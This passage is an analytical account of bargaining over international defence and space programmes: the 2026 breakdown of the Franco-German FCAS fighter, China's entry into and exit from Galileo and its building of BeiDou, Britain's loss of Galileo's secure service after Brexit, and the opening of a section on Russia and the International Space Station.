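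Two mediators finished their work in April without visible agreement between the companies, according to a summary of French press reports by Delfineo (2026). By then the German aerospace industry and the union IG Metall were pressing for two separate aircraft, with shared drones and a shared combat cloud. Großwald's *Dassault's Trappier Floats a Super-Rafale Fallback and Confirms an Airbus Eurodrone Rupture* (2026) reports that Trappier stopped negotiating with Airbus over the fighter in April.

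Macron and Chancellor Friedrich Merz discussed the project at a summit in Montenegro in early June and concluded that they could not break the deadlock. *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project* (Rinke, 2026) reports that German officials made the decision public on 8 June. It is hard to say who left, because the companies had not agreed on the next phase and the two leaders chose to stop trying. Nobody had yet signed up to full development, the stage at which Eurofighter's members had accepted severe exit terms.

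France and Germany promised to continue the combat cloud, and officials wanted it to keep the FCAS name so that Macron would not have to declare the whole project over. But Trappier told the French Senate on 1 July that "a cloud is just water vapour" and argued that the armed forces needed a complete command-and-control system.

The break also damaged the joint Eurodrone surveillance aircraft project. Trappier accused Airbus of trying to push Dassault out, and Dassault was already seeking compensation for a change in its workshare. Großwald connects that dispute with France's decision in April to cut its funding for the drone, so the failure of FCAS may not be the only cause of the damage.

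### What each side had to fall back on

In the same Senate hearing, Trappier said that Dassault and its French partners had the technical ability to build the next fighter themselves, but he would not promise that they had the money. Loeve and Hepher report in *France's Dassault open to cooperation after fighter programme collapse* that he did not rule out a partner from outside Europe and mentioned Dassault's existing partnership with the United Arab Emirates. His "plan B" was a "Super Rafale", which he expected to cost less than the abandoned fighter.

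Großwald identifies this aircraft as the Rafale F5. France had announced development studies for it in October 2024 and expected it to enter service in 2032, according to the record of an Assemblée nationale hearing. It was therefore a real alternative when the talks failed, but an upgrade may not preserve every skill that a new design requires. Le Gleut and Conway-Mouret had warned that companies keep such skills only by working on real programmes, and that Dassault had not developed a new combat aircraft since the Rafale. If France relies on the F5 for too long, its next threat to go alone will be weaker.

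German industry responded within days. Airbus and seven other companies formed "Team Gen 6" and sent the government a paper on what they could contribute. Press agencies disagreed about the group's purpose. AFP called it a project to replace FCAS, according to *Airbus-led consortium to launch German-backed fighter jet project after FCAS collapse* (Euronews, 2026). *Airbus-led alliance lobbies Germany on fighter jet project* (Hepher and Heine, Reuters, 2026) cited industry sources who said the companies were not trying to launch a new fighter.

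Germany's defence minister, Boris Pistorius, has since said that German industry could not manage such a project alone. According to dpa-AFX's *Pistorius* (2026), he said in November that either Germany could join the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), the British, Italian and Japanese fighter project, or Airbus could develop a new aircraft with other European partners. He expects a decision by the end of March 2027, although Team Gen 6 had asked for one before the end of 2026, according to Aviation Week's *German ‘Team Gen 6’ Urges Future Fighter Decision This Year*.

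| Option | Target date | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| France upgrades the Rafale to the F5 standard | 2032 | It is not a new design |
| France leads a new fighter | None yet | Money, or a partner who accepts French leadership |
| Germany joins GCAP | 2035 | The members already have a schedule and an industrial structure |
| Germany starts a new European project | Early 2040s | No partner has committed itself |

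In October, Politico reported on an internal German defence ministry paper in which officials preferred to build a new fighter with Sweden and Spain. Officials argued that the three countries had similar military needs and suggested a joint venture between Airbus and the Swedish manufacturer Saab, with Saab's existing Gripen E filling the gap until the new aircraft was ready. Linnemann (2026) points out in *Schweden oder Briten* that Sweden had made no firm commitment and was at an earlier stage of planning than Germany had reached in FCAS, and that Airbus and Saab might quarrel over leadership just as Airbus and Dassault had.

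Linnemann also raised the possibility that somebody had leaked the paper to strengthen Germany's bargaining position with the GCAP countries. A leak would be an easy way to advertise an outside option, but it would be less effective because Sweden had not agreed to anything and GCAP's members know that a new project would deliver its aircraft at least five years after theirs.

### How GCAP's members received a latecomer

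The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, raised German participation in GCAP with Merz in Berlin on 8 October 2026. The German government agreed to explore the idea but called this "neither a decision nor a pre-decision", according to Großwald's *Burnham Offers Germany a Route Into GCAP With Italy and Japan* (2026). Airbus's chief executive, Guillaume Faury, said later that month that his company could join, according to Euronews' *Airbus will Kampfflugzeug-Deal mit Großbritannien, Japan und Italien nach Rivalen-Aus* (2026). He had already called in January 2025 for FCAS and GCAP to move closer together to save money.

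A new member brings money and expertise but also wants a share of the work. *Germany welcome in GCAP, but new Leonardo boss warns about timing* (Kington, 2026) reports that the head of the Italian company Leonardo acknowledged those benefits in June while warning about the timing. If four countries shared the work equally, each existing member's share would fall from a third to a quarter. The members would have to reopen their industrial arrangements while trying to deliver the first aircraft in 2035. Pistorius himself said that a long delay would be hard for anyone involved to accept.

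On 14 November the Financial Times reported that Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, had resisted making Germany an equal partner and had proposed observer status instead. The Italian defence ministry called the report "entirely misleading". D'Urso (2026) reports in *Italy Backs Germany's GCAP Full Membership Ambitions* that, according to the ministry, Italy had suggested Germany start as an observer, but only so that the members could share information immediately while Germany moved towards full membership.

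The two accounts describe the same Italian proposal but give different reasons for it. An observer has no part in designing or developing the aircraft, so if Germany waited long for full membership, it would join after the others had made most of the important choices. *Kampfjet-Nachfolge* (Linnemann, 2026), written on 17 November, questioned the denial because Italy and Japan had both responded coolly to Burnham's approach. A firm date for full membership would be better evidence of Italy's intentions than either the report or the denial.

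FCAS had admitted a latecomer, Belgium, on similar terms, making it an observer in June 2024. The Turin signatories of 1985 had offered latecomers full places, which was easier because they had only just agreed on the aircraft. GCAP's joint company, Edgewing, received a £4.6 billion development contract in July 2026, three months before Burnham approached Merz.

### What the threats achieved

Dassault's resistance kept it in charge of the fighter in 2022 and helped it protect its know-how. German deputies used their control of funding to defend German technology. But each gain lasted only until the next contract, and the partners never flew a demonstrator.

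Le Gleut and Conway-Mouret expected the Rafale and an improved Eurofighter to stay in service until about 2060, so both air forces would still have fighters while their governments argued. In 1985 France had been better able to wait than its partners, but this time both sides could wait, so a deadline put little pressure on either to make concessions.

When the project ended, Germany had neither a funded design of its own nor a partner ready to sign. A threat to leave would normally look like a bluff in that position, but it can be credible if the government no longer values the project. Merz had openly questioned whether his air force still needed a crewed fighter of this kind. He also said that Germany, unlike France, did not need one that could carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier. Germany had by then ordered the American F-35 for its own nuclear role.

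Trappier explains the failure by saying that partners must accept the rules from the start. He also argues that compromises between countries produce larger aircraft that cost more and sell less well abroad. Some French politicians put more of the blame on their own government. Rimbert complained in October 2025 that the Bundestag consistently backed Airbus, while Paris gave Dassault less support and so weakened its own position in the talks. Her argument has some force, although Dassault was itself a stubborn negotiator.

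Airbus blames Dassault for the breakdown. Pistorius said in June that the problems had been evident "for quite some time" and that Berlin had been discussing other options for months. The Germans who wanted two aircraft could fairly conclude that the governments should have separated the projects sooner, since Germany will now choose a partner almost ten years after FCAS began.

Spain had expected to pay as much as France or Germany for the 2021 phase, yet it was Macron and Merz who decided to end the fighter. *Airbus unveils Team Gen 6 to pursue next-gen fighter after FCAS collapse* (Singsit, 2026) reports that a group of Spanish companies is working alongside Team Gen 6, and Linnemann considers Spain certain to join any new European project. The main danger for Spain is that Germany chooses GCAP. The programme's members are reluctant to divide the work four ways, so Spain would find it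 even harder to join as a fifth member.

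## China's partnership in Galileo and its move to BeiDou

China joined Galileo, Europe's satellite-navigation system, on terms that excluded access to the signal most useful to armed forces, whereas the partners in the European fighter projects could all expect to fly the finished aircraft. China lost its seat in the programme at the end of 2006. It then expanded BeiDou, the small navigation system it already had, into a global one.

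### What Galileo was for

A navigation receiver finds its position by measuring how long signals take to reach it from several satellites (UN-SPIDER, 2013). Three satellites would be enough if the receiver's clock were perfect, and a fourth lets the receiver correct its clock. Radio signals travel about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so a satellite clock that is wrong by ten billionths of a second puts the measured distance off by about three metres. Galileo's satellites therefore carry atomic clocks accurate to within a billionth of a second, according to EU Space's *OBSERVER*.

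In the 1990s Europeans relied on GPS, which the American military runs. The European Court of Auditors' *The management of the Galileo programme's development and validation phase* (2009) lists three motives for building Galileo: political independence, expected economic benefits and a wish for the most sophisticated system available. Matias's *E.U.-China Partnership on the Galileo Satellite System* (2007) adds that the Kosovo war had shown how fully European forces depended on GPS.

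Galileo's open service is free to anyone with a receiver. Its encrypted Public Regulated Service (PRS) serves police, emergency services and armed forces, and governments control who may use it. Britain later lost access to the PRS through Brexit.

### What the 2003 agreement gave China

The EU and China signed their agreement in Beijing on 30 October 2003. Europe wanted Chinese money and access to a large market, and China wanted technology and a role in a system that the United States did not control. The text, published by the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office as *Co-operation Agreement on a Civil Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS)* (2007), covers research, manufacturing, training, radio frequencies and market development. China would have needed a separate agreement for access to the system's security features, critical controls, classified information or Public Regulated Service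 (PRS).

Under an equally important clause, the agreement did not affect the European rules on the Galileo Joint Undertaking, the body managing the system's development, or on any body that replaced it. China's seat therefore depended on rules that Europe could change alone. Either side could end the agreement at three months' notice, though intellectual property rights already acquired would survive. In August 2007 the British government still marked the text as not in force.

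China's National Remote Sensing Centre joined the Joint Undertaking in October 2004. China committed 200 million euros, 70 million for development and 130 million for deployment, according to a statement from the Undertaking printed in Times Higher Education's *Concrete involvement of Chinese Industries in the Galileo Programme* (2005). AFP's *China To Sign Seven Satellite Navigation Contracts With EU* (2005) reported that the Undertaking's director said no other potential partner was ready to contribute as much.

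China gave Europe far less than the 200 million. It paid 5 million euros into the Undertaking's capital, and SpaceNews reported in June 2006 that officials expected to refund most of this. China was to spend almost all of the 200 million at home, on ground installations and its own navigation industry. The European Court of Auditors found that China and Israel, the other outside member, never fully mobilised the money meant for their own companies. The deployment money was for a phase that began after China had lost its seat.

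On 28 July 2005, Chinese firms signed the first three of seven contracts planned for that summer. These covered a system for fishing fleets, studies of how the upper atmosphere distorts signals, and standards for location services. The Undertaking was still evaluating a fourth project, a test range in China. Chinese industry was also to supply search-and-rescue equipment for the first four test satellites, and three Chinese experts worked in the Undertaking's Brussels office. Most of this work concerned ways to use Galileo, and very little of it would have taught a company how to build a navigation satellite.

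### How China lost its seat

American officials had opposed Galileo before China joined. In 2001 the deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, warned NATO members that Galileo might interfere with American military operations. France wanted to put PRS on the same frequencies as the new military signal of GPS, which would have stopped the United States from jamming one without jamming the other. Washington threatened to end all cooperation on satellite navigation, and the Europeans moved PRS to other frequencies. The two sides signed an agreement on their signals in June 2004.

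The United States also objected to China's entry, fearing that European technology would help modernise the Chinese armed forces and so weaken the arms embargo that Europe had imposed after the Tiananmen killings of 1989. American pressure gave European governments a reason to limit China's role, but its effect is hard to judge, because the 2003 agreement had already excluded the secure parts of Galileo and European ministers did not want outsiders supervising an encrypted service for their own police and soldiers.

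The Joint Undertaking closed on 31 December 2006, and a new European GNSS Supervisory Authority took over its activities (European Court of Auditors, 2013). The Authority was to own Galileo and have some oversight of PRS. In June 2006, European transport ministers had been close to agreeing that China could not join the Authority, according to SpaceNews. The change of rules excluded China, but Israel also lost its seat on the same day, so the new rule was not aimed only at China.

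A change in Galileo's funding then removed another possible role for China. Private companies were supposed to pay at least two thirds of the deployment cost and earn it back from users. Their negotiations with the Undertaking stalled in early 2007, and that autumn the EU decided to pay for everything from its own budget. This ended the commercial venture in which a foreign investor might still have found a place, though China had already lost its seat by then. "We were invited, and then we were uninvited," the European representative of China's main space contractor later told Inside GNSS's *Brussels View*.

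### Compass as a threat and as a plan

China had prepared an alternative before it lost its seat in Galileo. In spring 2006, Chinese officials told the Europeans that they would expand BeiDou, then a regional system of three satellites, into a global system called Compass. They added that Compass's military signal might use the same frequencies as Galileo's Public Regulated Service (PRS).

Several European officials suspected that Compass was a bargaining move to gain access to PRS. The commentary *compass chinese satnav or galileo bluff* (2006) also considered this possible, noting that China had ordered only 18 to 20 atomic clocks, too few for a global constellation of at least 21 satellites. Galileo's design used four clocks per satellite. Chinese officials replied that China had room for both systems because Compass was military and Galileo commercial.

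China could have meant the threat and still hoped to gain from it. It had satellites in orbit, had declared an independent system a priority in 2000, and was buying parts. Twenty clocks were enough to start a global system, though not to finish it. China no longer had a seat to bargain over by April 2007, when it launched its first navigation satellite into medium Earth orbit, which GPS and Galileo also use.

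### The quarrel over frequencies

Two navigation systems can share frequencies and both work normally. In a war, however, each side wants to jam the other's military signal and keep its own, and if the signals overlap, jamming one also jams the other. China was now overlapping its signal with Europe's, as France had wanted to overlap Galileo's with the American military signal.

The overlap also threatened Galileo's business plan, which was later dropped. The companies bidding to run the system needed revenues of 600 million euros a year and expected about a fifth of that, or 120 million euros, to come from government users of PRS. Those users might value the signal less because their own side could not protect it by jamming others.

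The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates radio frequencies, gives priority to whoever comes first. A state files for the frequencies it wants and must begin using them within a set period, which was then seven years, or its claim lapses. Galileo's most important deadline fell in 2006. According to Inside GNSS's *Inside Galileo*, Europe launched a test satellite, GIOVE-A, in December 2005 mainly to meet that deadline. The satellite began transmitting on 12 January 2006.

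American diplomats nevertheless thought China was better placed to claim the disputed frequencies, because it planned ten launches within two years and would have a working system first, according to US Embassy Berlin's *cable 09BERLIN430* (2009). GIOVE-A's early transmissions make that doubtful. The rule could not settle the dispute in any case, because ITU officials had said they could intervene only if one system interfered with another (SpaceNews, 2012), and neither side alleged interference.

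The outcome therefore depended on bargaining, and Europe had little to offer or threaten. Dinerman, in *Galileo gets a Chinese overlay*, observed that Europe had no military alliance with China and limited commercial influence there. He suggested that a credible threat to sell weapons to Taiwan might be its only leverage. Washington had got PRS moved by threatening to stop cooperating, but Europe had little cooperation left to withdraw because it had already ended most of its work with China on Galileo.

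In March 2009 a Chinese official told a conference in Munich that China hoped for an agreement before its next launches but could not wait for one, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *China asserts itself in GPS turf war* (2009). A Chinese professor told the newspaper that Europe would have to offer "good enough compensation". The European Space Agency (ESA) planned to buy Galileo's satellites in three batches, about two years apart, so that it could still change PRS. SpaceNews pointed out that moving the PRS signal would almost certainly mean reopening the 2004 agreement with the United States.

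In 2010 the EU still called the frequency overlap "unacceptable" in *European GNSS Programmes*, a presentation to a United Nations committee. Two years later the EU and China agreed to discuss it under ITU procedures and planned to meet in Paris that December, according to GPS World's *EU to Meet with China on Nav Dispute*. By then, 11 BeiDou satellites and two Galileo satellites were in orbit. Chinese accounts date the end of the talks to 2015, when Europe accepted that the two systems would share the frequencies, which let China keep its signal where it wanted.

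### BeiDou without Europe

BeiDou began initial operations in December 2011 and covered much of the Asia-Pacific region by the end of 2012. Galileo, which the EU had expected to enter commercial operation in 2008, offered its first services only in December 2016. China completed BeiDou's global constellation in 2020.

Use of BeiDou has continued to grow. *Expansión del sistema de navegación BeiDou* (2026), on a Chinese state news site, cites an industry association's count of almost 42 million BeiDou terminals in China in the first half of 2026, excluding consumer electronics. That was nearly 9 million more than a year earlier. More than 98 per cent of the smartphones made and sold in China in those six months could use the system. Most such phones also receive GPS, so the figure is better evidence of BeiDou's availability than of users' dependence on it.

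China finished upgrading its orbiting BeiDou satellites in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's BeiDou Navigation Satellite System completes in-orbit upgrade* (2026). The next generation will have stronger links between satellites, better resistance to interference and more autonomous timekeeping, according to China Daily's *Beidou to go global with new satellites* (2026).

### Did Galileo give China the technology?

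Reuters' *In satellite tech race, China hitched a ride from Europe* (December 2013) is the best-known case that the know-how for BeiDou came from China's partnership with the EU. It drew on diplomatic cables, technical journals and interviews with European researchers. A Belgian receiver maker had tested BeiDou's new signal and found it better than expected for a first attempt.

China had launched two BeiDou satellites in 2000 and a third in 2003, before it signed with the EU, and the agreement recognised "the advanced state" of its navigation work. These dates show that China had not taken the idea of a national system from Galileo, but not that it could already build a global one. The early BeiDou satellites relayed signals between users and a ground station, which calculated the positions, so they did not need precise clocks on board. Satellites in a system like GPS do, so China most needed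 to buy such clocks or learn to make them.

China bought some of its atomic clocks from Temex, the Swiss company that was also building Galileo's. Temex's chief executive, Pascal Rochet, told SpaceNews in June 2006 that the 18 to 20 clocks were rubidium models, about three times less accurate than Galileo's rubidium clocks. Temex had designed them itself, and the Swiss government had approved the export. Rochet's account contradicts Dinerman's claim that China was buying the more accurate hydrogen masers. ESA had paid for and owned the maser technology, so Temex could not export it without ESA's approval.

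The sale is good evidence that China relied on European hardware but weak evidence that it needed the partnership to get it. Switzerland was not an EU member, and Rochet described Swiss policy as allowing exports that no international embargo covered. The trade also continued after China's seat in the partnership ended. According to Inside GNSS, Temex's clock business, which became SpectraTime, kept supplying both Galileo and BeiDou's second generation.

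China was also learning to make atomic clocks. Rochet understood that about 80 Chinese scientists had worked on them for five or six years. Their clocks still had faults, but he expected them to match his company's rubidium clocks within three or four years.

China probably did learn from Galileo in less visible ways. Its experts in Brussels could see how Europe organised a global system, and its engineers could study the published signal designs. In 2010 researchers at Tsinghua University published their own version of the signal shape that GPS and Galileo had agreed to share, designed to perform equally well while avoiding the European patents. This took more skill than copying. The partnership may have saved China some time, but the contracts China received and the clocks it bought do not support the claim that BeiDou's know-how came from Galileo.

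### What joining and leaving were worth

China paid a deposit of 5 million euros and gained contracts for its companies, a place in the Brussels office and a close view of a rival's plans. It gave up little in return because it continued BeiDou throughout. A partner without a national programme would have learned less from the same access and would have had nowhere to use that knowledge afterwards.

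Membership in Galileo could never have given China a secure military signal. According to SpaceNews, China later said that it had also asked the United States and Russia for access to their systems and that both had refused full access. Building BeiDou gave China a signal that no foreign government can switch off, but it had to pay for the whole constellation. Its exclusion from Galileo probably strengthened domestic support for that expense, though China had decided to build an independent system before it was excluded.

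Europe avoided the risk of having China inside the body that oversaw PRS. It lost a contributor whose cash had been a very small part of the budget, and gained a competitor in the market it had hoped to enter through the partnership. A European Commission official admitted to Inside GNSS that Chinese participation in other EU research had also fallen for a time.

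## Britain's loss of Galileo's secure service after Brexit

Unlike China, Britain had a right to use Galileo's encrypted Public Regulated Service (PRS) because it was an EU member. British companies were also helping to build the service. Britain voted to leave the EU in June 2016, gave formal notice in March 2017 and left on 31 January 2020, though most EU rules applied to it until the end of that year. The dispute over Galileo peaked in 2018, after Britain had given notice but while it was still a member.

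### What Britain had put in

Press reports usually put Britain's spending on Galileo at £1 billion to £1.2 billion, but ministers would not confirm a figure. Truss (2018) wrote in *Galileo System*, a reply to a parliamentary question, that Britain contributed to the EU budget as a whole and not to individual programmes. Adding up spending over three periods still gives a total close to the press figures.

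| Period | Cost of Galileo | British share | British contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2007 | €1.5 billion | 16% | €240 million |
| 2007–2013 | €3.4 billion | 12.5% | €425 million |
| 2014–2020 | about €5.1 billion | 12.3% | about €630 million |

The first two rows are based on a ministerial answer by Clark (2015), in *Galileo System*. The third is a rougher estimate, calculated by subtracting the first two periods from the projected cost of €10 billion by 2020 in the Centre for European Reform's *Moving on after Galileo*, then applying the average British share of the EU budget given by Callanan (2021), in *Galileo System*. The total is about €1.3 billion, or roughly £1.15 billion at 2018 exchange rates. Britain paid only the first €240 million of this specifically for Galileo, through the European Space Agency (ESA).

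British companies did some of the hardest work on Galileo. Surrey Satellite Technology (SSTL), a subsidiary of Airbus, built the navigation electronics for all the satellites. The British arm of the Canadian firm CGI developed the encryption for the Public Regulated Service (PRS), and Airbus worked on the ground control system from Britain. Before the referendum, officials expected British firms to win about a quarter of the remaining contracts in the EU's 2014–2020 budget period, according to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018).

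Britain also hosted two sensor stations in the South Atlantic, on the Falkland Islands and Ascension Island. Sensor stations check the satellites' signals so that operators can correct errors. A back-up security monitoring centre was at Swanwick in southern England.

### The rule for non-members

The rule that shut Britain out was the European Union's *Decision No 1104/2011/EU* (2011), which gives member states unlimited and uninterrupted access to PRS. A non-member must first sign two agreements with the EU, one on protecting classified information and one on access to PRS. The access agreement may allow the non-member's companies to make PRS receivers, but not security modules, the parts of a receiver that handle the secret keys. Hosting a ground station does not by itself entitle a country to PRS.

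Britain was a member when the EU adopted these rules, and the EU's chief negotiator pointed out that the members had adopted them unanimously (Barnier, *The Future Of The EU Foreign, Security And Defence Policy Post Brexit*, 2018). Britain probably could not have blocked them alone, because the Decision went through the EU's ordinary legislative procedure, which normally requires only a large majority of governments. But it had agreed to them, and in 2018 it was still writing them into its own law (UK Government, *Transposition note for Decision No 1104/2011/EU*, 2018). In April 2018 a committee of British MPs concluded that the EU could exclude Britain from the service (European Scrutiny Committee, *UK can be excluded from Galileo Public Regulated Service*, 2018).

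The Commission, the EU's executive, offered Britain a way to use PRS as a non-member, but the defence ministry thought this inadequate. Its head of space policy, Nick Ayling, told MPs that a user could receive the signal without knowing how it would behave under attack, and that Britain would not guide missiles with a signal it did not fully understand. The ministry also wanted to make its own PRS security modules at home so that it could increase production quickly in a war. For GPS, it had to apply for American licences to obtain such modules.

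### From the January letter to the end of talks

Brexit affected British firms long before Britain left the EU. From late 2016 or early 2017, the Commission put clauses into Galileo contracts that would force companies to move PRS work into the EU after March 2019, when Britain was then expected to leave. Rebecca Evernden of the UK Space Agency described these clauses at a hearing on space policy, recorded in the House of Lords Select Committee on the European Union's *Brexit* (2018). British officials hoped that a joint report on the withdrawal terms, agreed in December 2017, would solve the problem, because it let British participants stay in EU programmes until the end of 2020.

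On 24 January 2018, the Commission's secretary-general, Alexander Italianer, wrote to Britain's representative in Brussels, warning that British involvement in discussions about PRS after 2019 "could irretrievably compromise the integrity" of the system.

Britain then tried to use its vote in ESA, which buys Galileo's satellites for the EU but is not an EU body. Greg Clark, the business secretary, threatened in May to veto the next round of contracts, and ESA postponed its decision, according to *The fight over Galileo satellite programme encapsulates the EU's attitude to Brexit* (Fox, 2018).

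The UK Government's *Technical Note* of 24 May set out Britain's terms. Britain wanted guaranteed use of PRS, the right to make security modules, access for its firms to every contract, and seats at the programme's security meetings but not its other meetings. It also asked the EU to reopen tenders already under way. In return, it offered to pay a share of the costs, keep hosting the ground stations and follow the same security rules as members. The note said that any gap in British involvement would be an "irreparable security risk", which meant the EU could end the matter simply by letting the contracts go ahead.

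ESA's members voted on the contracts on 13 June. They traditionally approved such contracts unanimously, but the Commission took over the financial risk from the agency so that a majority would be enough, and Britain was outvoted. Britain's threat in May had worked only while ESA kept to its practice of unanimity, much as China's seat in Galileo had depended on rules that Europe could change alone.

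Further talks did not bring the two sides closer. On 30 November the prime minister, Theresa May, announced that Britain would look for alternatives, because its forces could not rely on "a system that we cannot be sure of". Her science minister, Sam Gyimah, resigned the same day over the wider Brexit deal, calling the Galileo negotiation "stacked against us from the very beginning" (DW's *Post-Brexit UK won't use EU's Galileo satellites* (2018)).

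EU rules barred Britain from design work and decisions on Galileo's secure service, the Public Regulated Service (PRS), but Britain turned down the chance to negotiate access as a user. Negotiating may not have achieved much. Norway helped to pay for Galileo, hosted two of its stations and had a security agreement with the EU, yet it still had no PRS agreement in April 2018 (Centre for European Reform, 2018). The United States was also still waiting for one.

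### Trust and equal treatment

The EU's case rested on how rules would be enforced as well as on whether Britain would keep secrets. Barnier (2018), in *Speech By Michel Barnier At The 28th Congress*, argued that EU members trust one another because they share rules, supervision and a court. Using data protection as an example, he asked who would take action against Britain if it broke the rules after leaving. The same question applies to PRS, because Britain promised to follow the security rules but its technical note did not say who would enforce them.

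A senior EU official told reporters that Britain wanted to turn Galileo into "a joint EU-UK programme" and would in practice gain the power to switch off the signal for everyone (Cyprus Mail's *UK threatens to demand money from EU in Brexit feud* (2018)). This was an exaggeration, because Britain had said it did not want the power to restrict the service except where British infrastructure was involved. The official also objected, with more reason, that Britain might see information that some members did not receive. The Commission told British officials that no other outsider had asked to understand the system so deeply. If the Commission had agreed, Norway and the United States could have asked for the same.

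Gyimah replied that Britain was not like other non-members because it had helped to pay for and build Galileo. He said the idea that Britain could not be trusted on security was "for the birds", and the defence minister Guto Bebb compared the request to what Britain shared with its NATO partners every day. British ministers also cited their close relationship with the United States over GPS. That comparison only partly supports their case, because Britain needed American licences for its GPS modules and was asking the EU for a right to manufacture that the United States had not given it.

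Security rules seem to have mattered more in the Galileo dispute than a wish to punish Britain or take its business. British ministers suspected that the Commission was using Galileo as a bargaining tactic, or that continental firms wanted the work, and those firms did stand to gain. But the EU later readmitted Britain to Copernicus, its Earth-observation programme, which also offers valuable contracts. Gyimah had predicted in July 2018 that Copernicus would be easier, because its rules allowed non-members to take part.

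### Why Britain could not get its money back

In its technical note, the government wrote that if the EU restricted British access, Britain's past contribution "should be discussed". Reports put the possible claim at up to £1 billion. A senior EU official replied that there was no basis for it.

Britain's claim for repayment over Galileo was weak because it had agreed in December 2017 to leave the EU's space assets out of the financial settlement. It later argued that it had agreed only on the understanding that it would keep full access, but the sentence it quoted from the joint report contained no such condition. Ministers' answers to parliament about the EU budget also made it hard to claim repayment for a single programme.

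Britain also could not collect the money without the EU's consent or a favourable legal ruling, and the Centre for European Reform noted that London was wary of reopening talks on the Brexit bill. After May's announcement, a British official still called repayment a "live issue". When a member of the House of Lords asked in 2021 how much Britain had recovered, Callanan did not mention any refund.

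### Ground stations and British know-how

Britain never openly threatened to close its South Atlantic stations. It listed them among the benefits of keeping Britain in Galileo, and when a member of the House of Lords asked Gyimah about retaliation, he talked instead about the delays the EU would suffer. Closing the stations would have damaged a system that Britain still hoped to use and given the EU a reason to put replacements on friendlier territory. Norway's two stations, on Svalbard and in Antarctica, show that the EU could place equipment in remote areas without British help.

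RUSI's *Brexit in Space* reports that the EU had already moved the back-up monitoring centre from Britain to Spain, which a Commission spokesperson called a consequence of Brexit. Britain's offer in May to keep hosting the centre at Swanwick therefore had little value.

British expertise was a better source of leverage. The government estimated that excluding British firms from security work could delay Galileo by up to three years and add up to €1 billion to its cost. The government was an interested party, but ESA's navigation director, Paul Verhoef, also warned of delays. Even so, €1 billion was about a tenth of what the EU planned to spend on Galileo from 2021 to 2027, and some member states would gain the work that Britain lost.

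Fox reported that ministers were exploring ways to stop the transfer of PRS encryption technology from Britain to Thales in France. Blocking the transfer might have hurt the EU more than closing a ground station, but much of the knowledge belonged to international companies that wanted to keep their contracts. Horten (2018) reports that the head of Airbus's space and defence business in Britain told MPs the company would have to move all the work to France and Germany on the first day to win the next ground-control contract. Bebb also said that withdrawing from European projects before Brexit would not show goodwill. Britain still hoped for a broad security agreement with the same governments.

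### The British satellite system that nobody built

Britain's most ambitious threat was to build its own navigation system. Officials had begun studying the idea in 2017. In June 2018 Bebb told MPs it would cost £3 billion to £5 billion and could be ready by the mid-2020s. He expected the Treasury to pay, though he had not personally discussed it with the chancellor. That August the government set aside £92 million for engineering and design studies.

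The timetable soon looked optimistic, as a later ministerial answer, published by Parallel Parliament, gave the same cost but a ten-year construction period. This meant spending £300 million to £500 million a year, when Britain's entire space budget was £370 million. Bleddyn Bowen, a space-policy specialist at the University of Leicester, warned of large overruns because Britain could not simply copy Galileo's technology. Britain would also have depended on other countries to launch the satellites, according to DW.

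Britain had less need for its own system than China had for BeiDou. It already had access to the encrypted military signal of GPS, which about 90 per cent of its military capability used. PRS would have been a backup in case GPS failed or an enemy jammed it. A backup was useful, but £3 billion to £5 billion was a lot to pay for one. If the EU refused Britain's terms, Britain would probably be better off relying on GPS than building its own system, so its threat to build one was not very credible. A British system would also not have hurt the EU much, beyond making it harder for European forces and arms companies to work with Britain.

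The government cancelled the project in September 2020 and began looking at a wider mix of technologies. The Commons Defence Committee complained in 2022 that Britain had spent tens of millions of pounds considering a replacement for Galileo, and called the country's approach to navigation "deficient", Janes reported.

Two months before the cancellation, Britain and the Indian company Bharti had each agreed to invest $500 million in OneWeb, a bankrupt satellite-internet company. A UK Space Agency spokesman told eoPortal that navigation "wasn't the rationale" for the investment, although later OneWeb satellites might provide a useful back-up signal. Some commentators saw OneWeb as a substitute for Galileo, but its satellites fly much lower than navigation satellites, so each covers a smaller part of the Earth. Ayling had told MPs in 2018 that the higher orbit was more efficient because it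 needed fewer satellites and ground stations. OneWeb merged with the French operator Eutelsat in 2023, leaving Britain with a minority stake in the combined company.

### What Britain kept and lost

Most people in Britain noticed no change, because their phones can still use Galileo's open signal. The armed forces kept access to GPS, and Britain stayed in the European Space Agency. British companies kept their staff and skills unless they chose to move them, and their subsidiaries in the EU can still bid for Galileo work.

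Britain lost its right to use PRS, Galileo's secure service, and its say over Galileo's development. Firms based in Britain can no longer bid for new contracts. According to the UK Government's *UK involvement in the EU Space Programme*, British users should also no longer rely on the safety service of EGNOS, a European system that makes satellite positions accurate enough to guide aircraft towards a runway. Evernden estimated in 2018 that several hundred British jobs depended on Galileo contracts, though she expected the companies to find other work. In 2021, the EU ordered its first 12 second-generation Galileo satellites from Thales Alenia Space in Italy and Airbus in Germany.

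British policy has since put more weight on back-ups that do not need satellites. A government framework published in October 2023 proposed a national eLoran system, which finds positions using signals from powerful radio transmitters on the ground, and ministers announced funding for it in 2025. Ayling had pointed out in 2018 that such transmitters can protect Britain and its surroundings but cannot guide British forces on the other side of the world.

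Relations with the EU have also improved. Britain rejoined Copernicus in January 2024, and in May 2025 the two sides signed the security and defence partnership that Theresa May's government had wanted, though it did not give Britain access to PRS. Talks on British participation in SAFE, the EU's €150 billion programme of loans for buying weapons, broke down in November 2025 because the two sides could not agree on how much Britain should pay to join.

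## Russia's announced departure from the International Space Station

Russia announced in July 2022 that it would leave the International Space Station, but it never gave formal notice and has not left. In July 2026 it agreed to help run the station through 2030.

### Who owns and runs what

The station began as an American project with Canadian, European and Japanese partners. They invited Russia to join in December 1993, citing its experience of long missions, according to the preamble to the 1998 agreement, printed in the Parliament of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999). The first modules reached orbit in late 1998, and crews have lived aboard since 2000.

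Each partner generally owns the modules it supplied and keeps legal control over them. The Russian segment includes the Zvezda service module, launched in 2000, and the Nauka laboratory, which arrived in 2021. The other segment contains the American, European and Japanese laboratories and a Canadian robotic arm. Zarya, the module that joins the two segments, is unusual because a Russian company built it but the United States paid for it and owns it. NASA had spent about $118 billion on the station by 2022, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of Risks to Sustaining ISS Operations through 2030* (2024).

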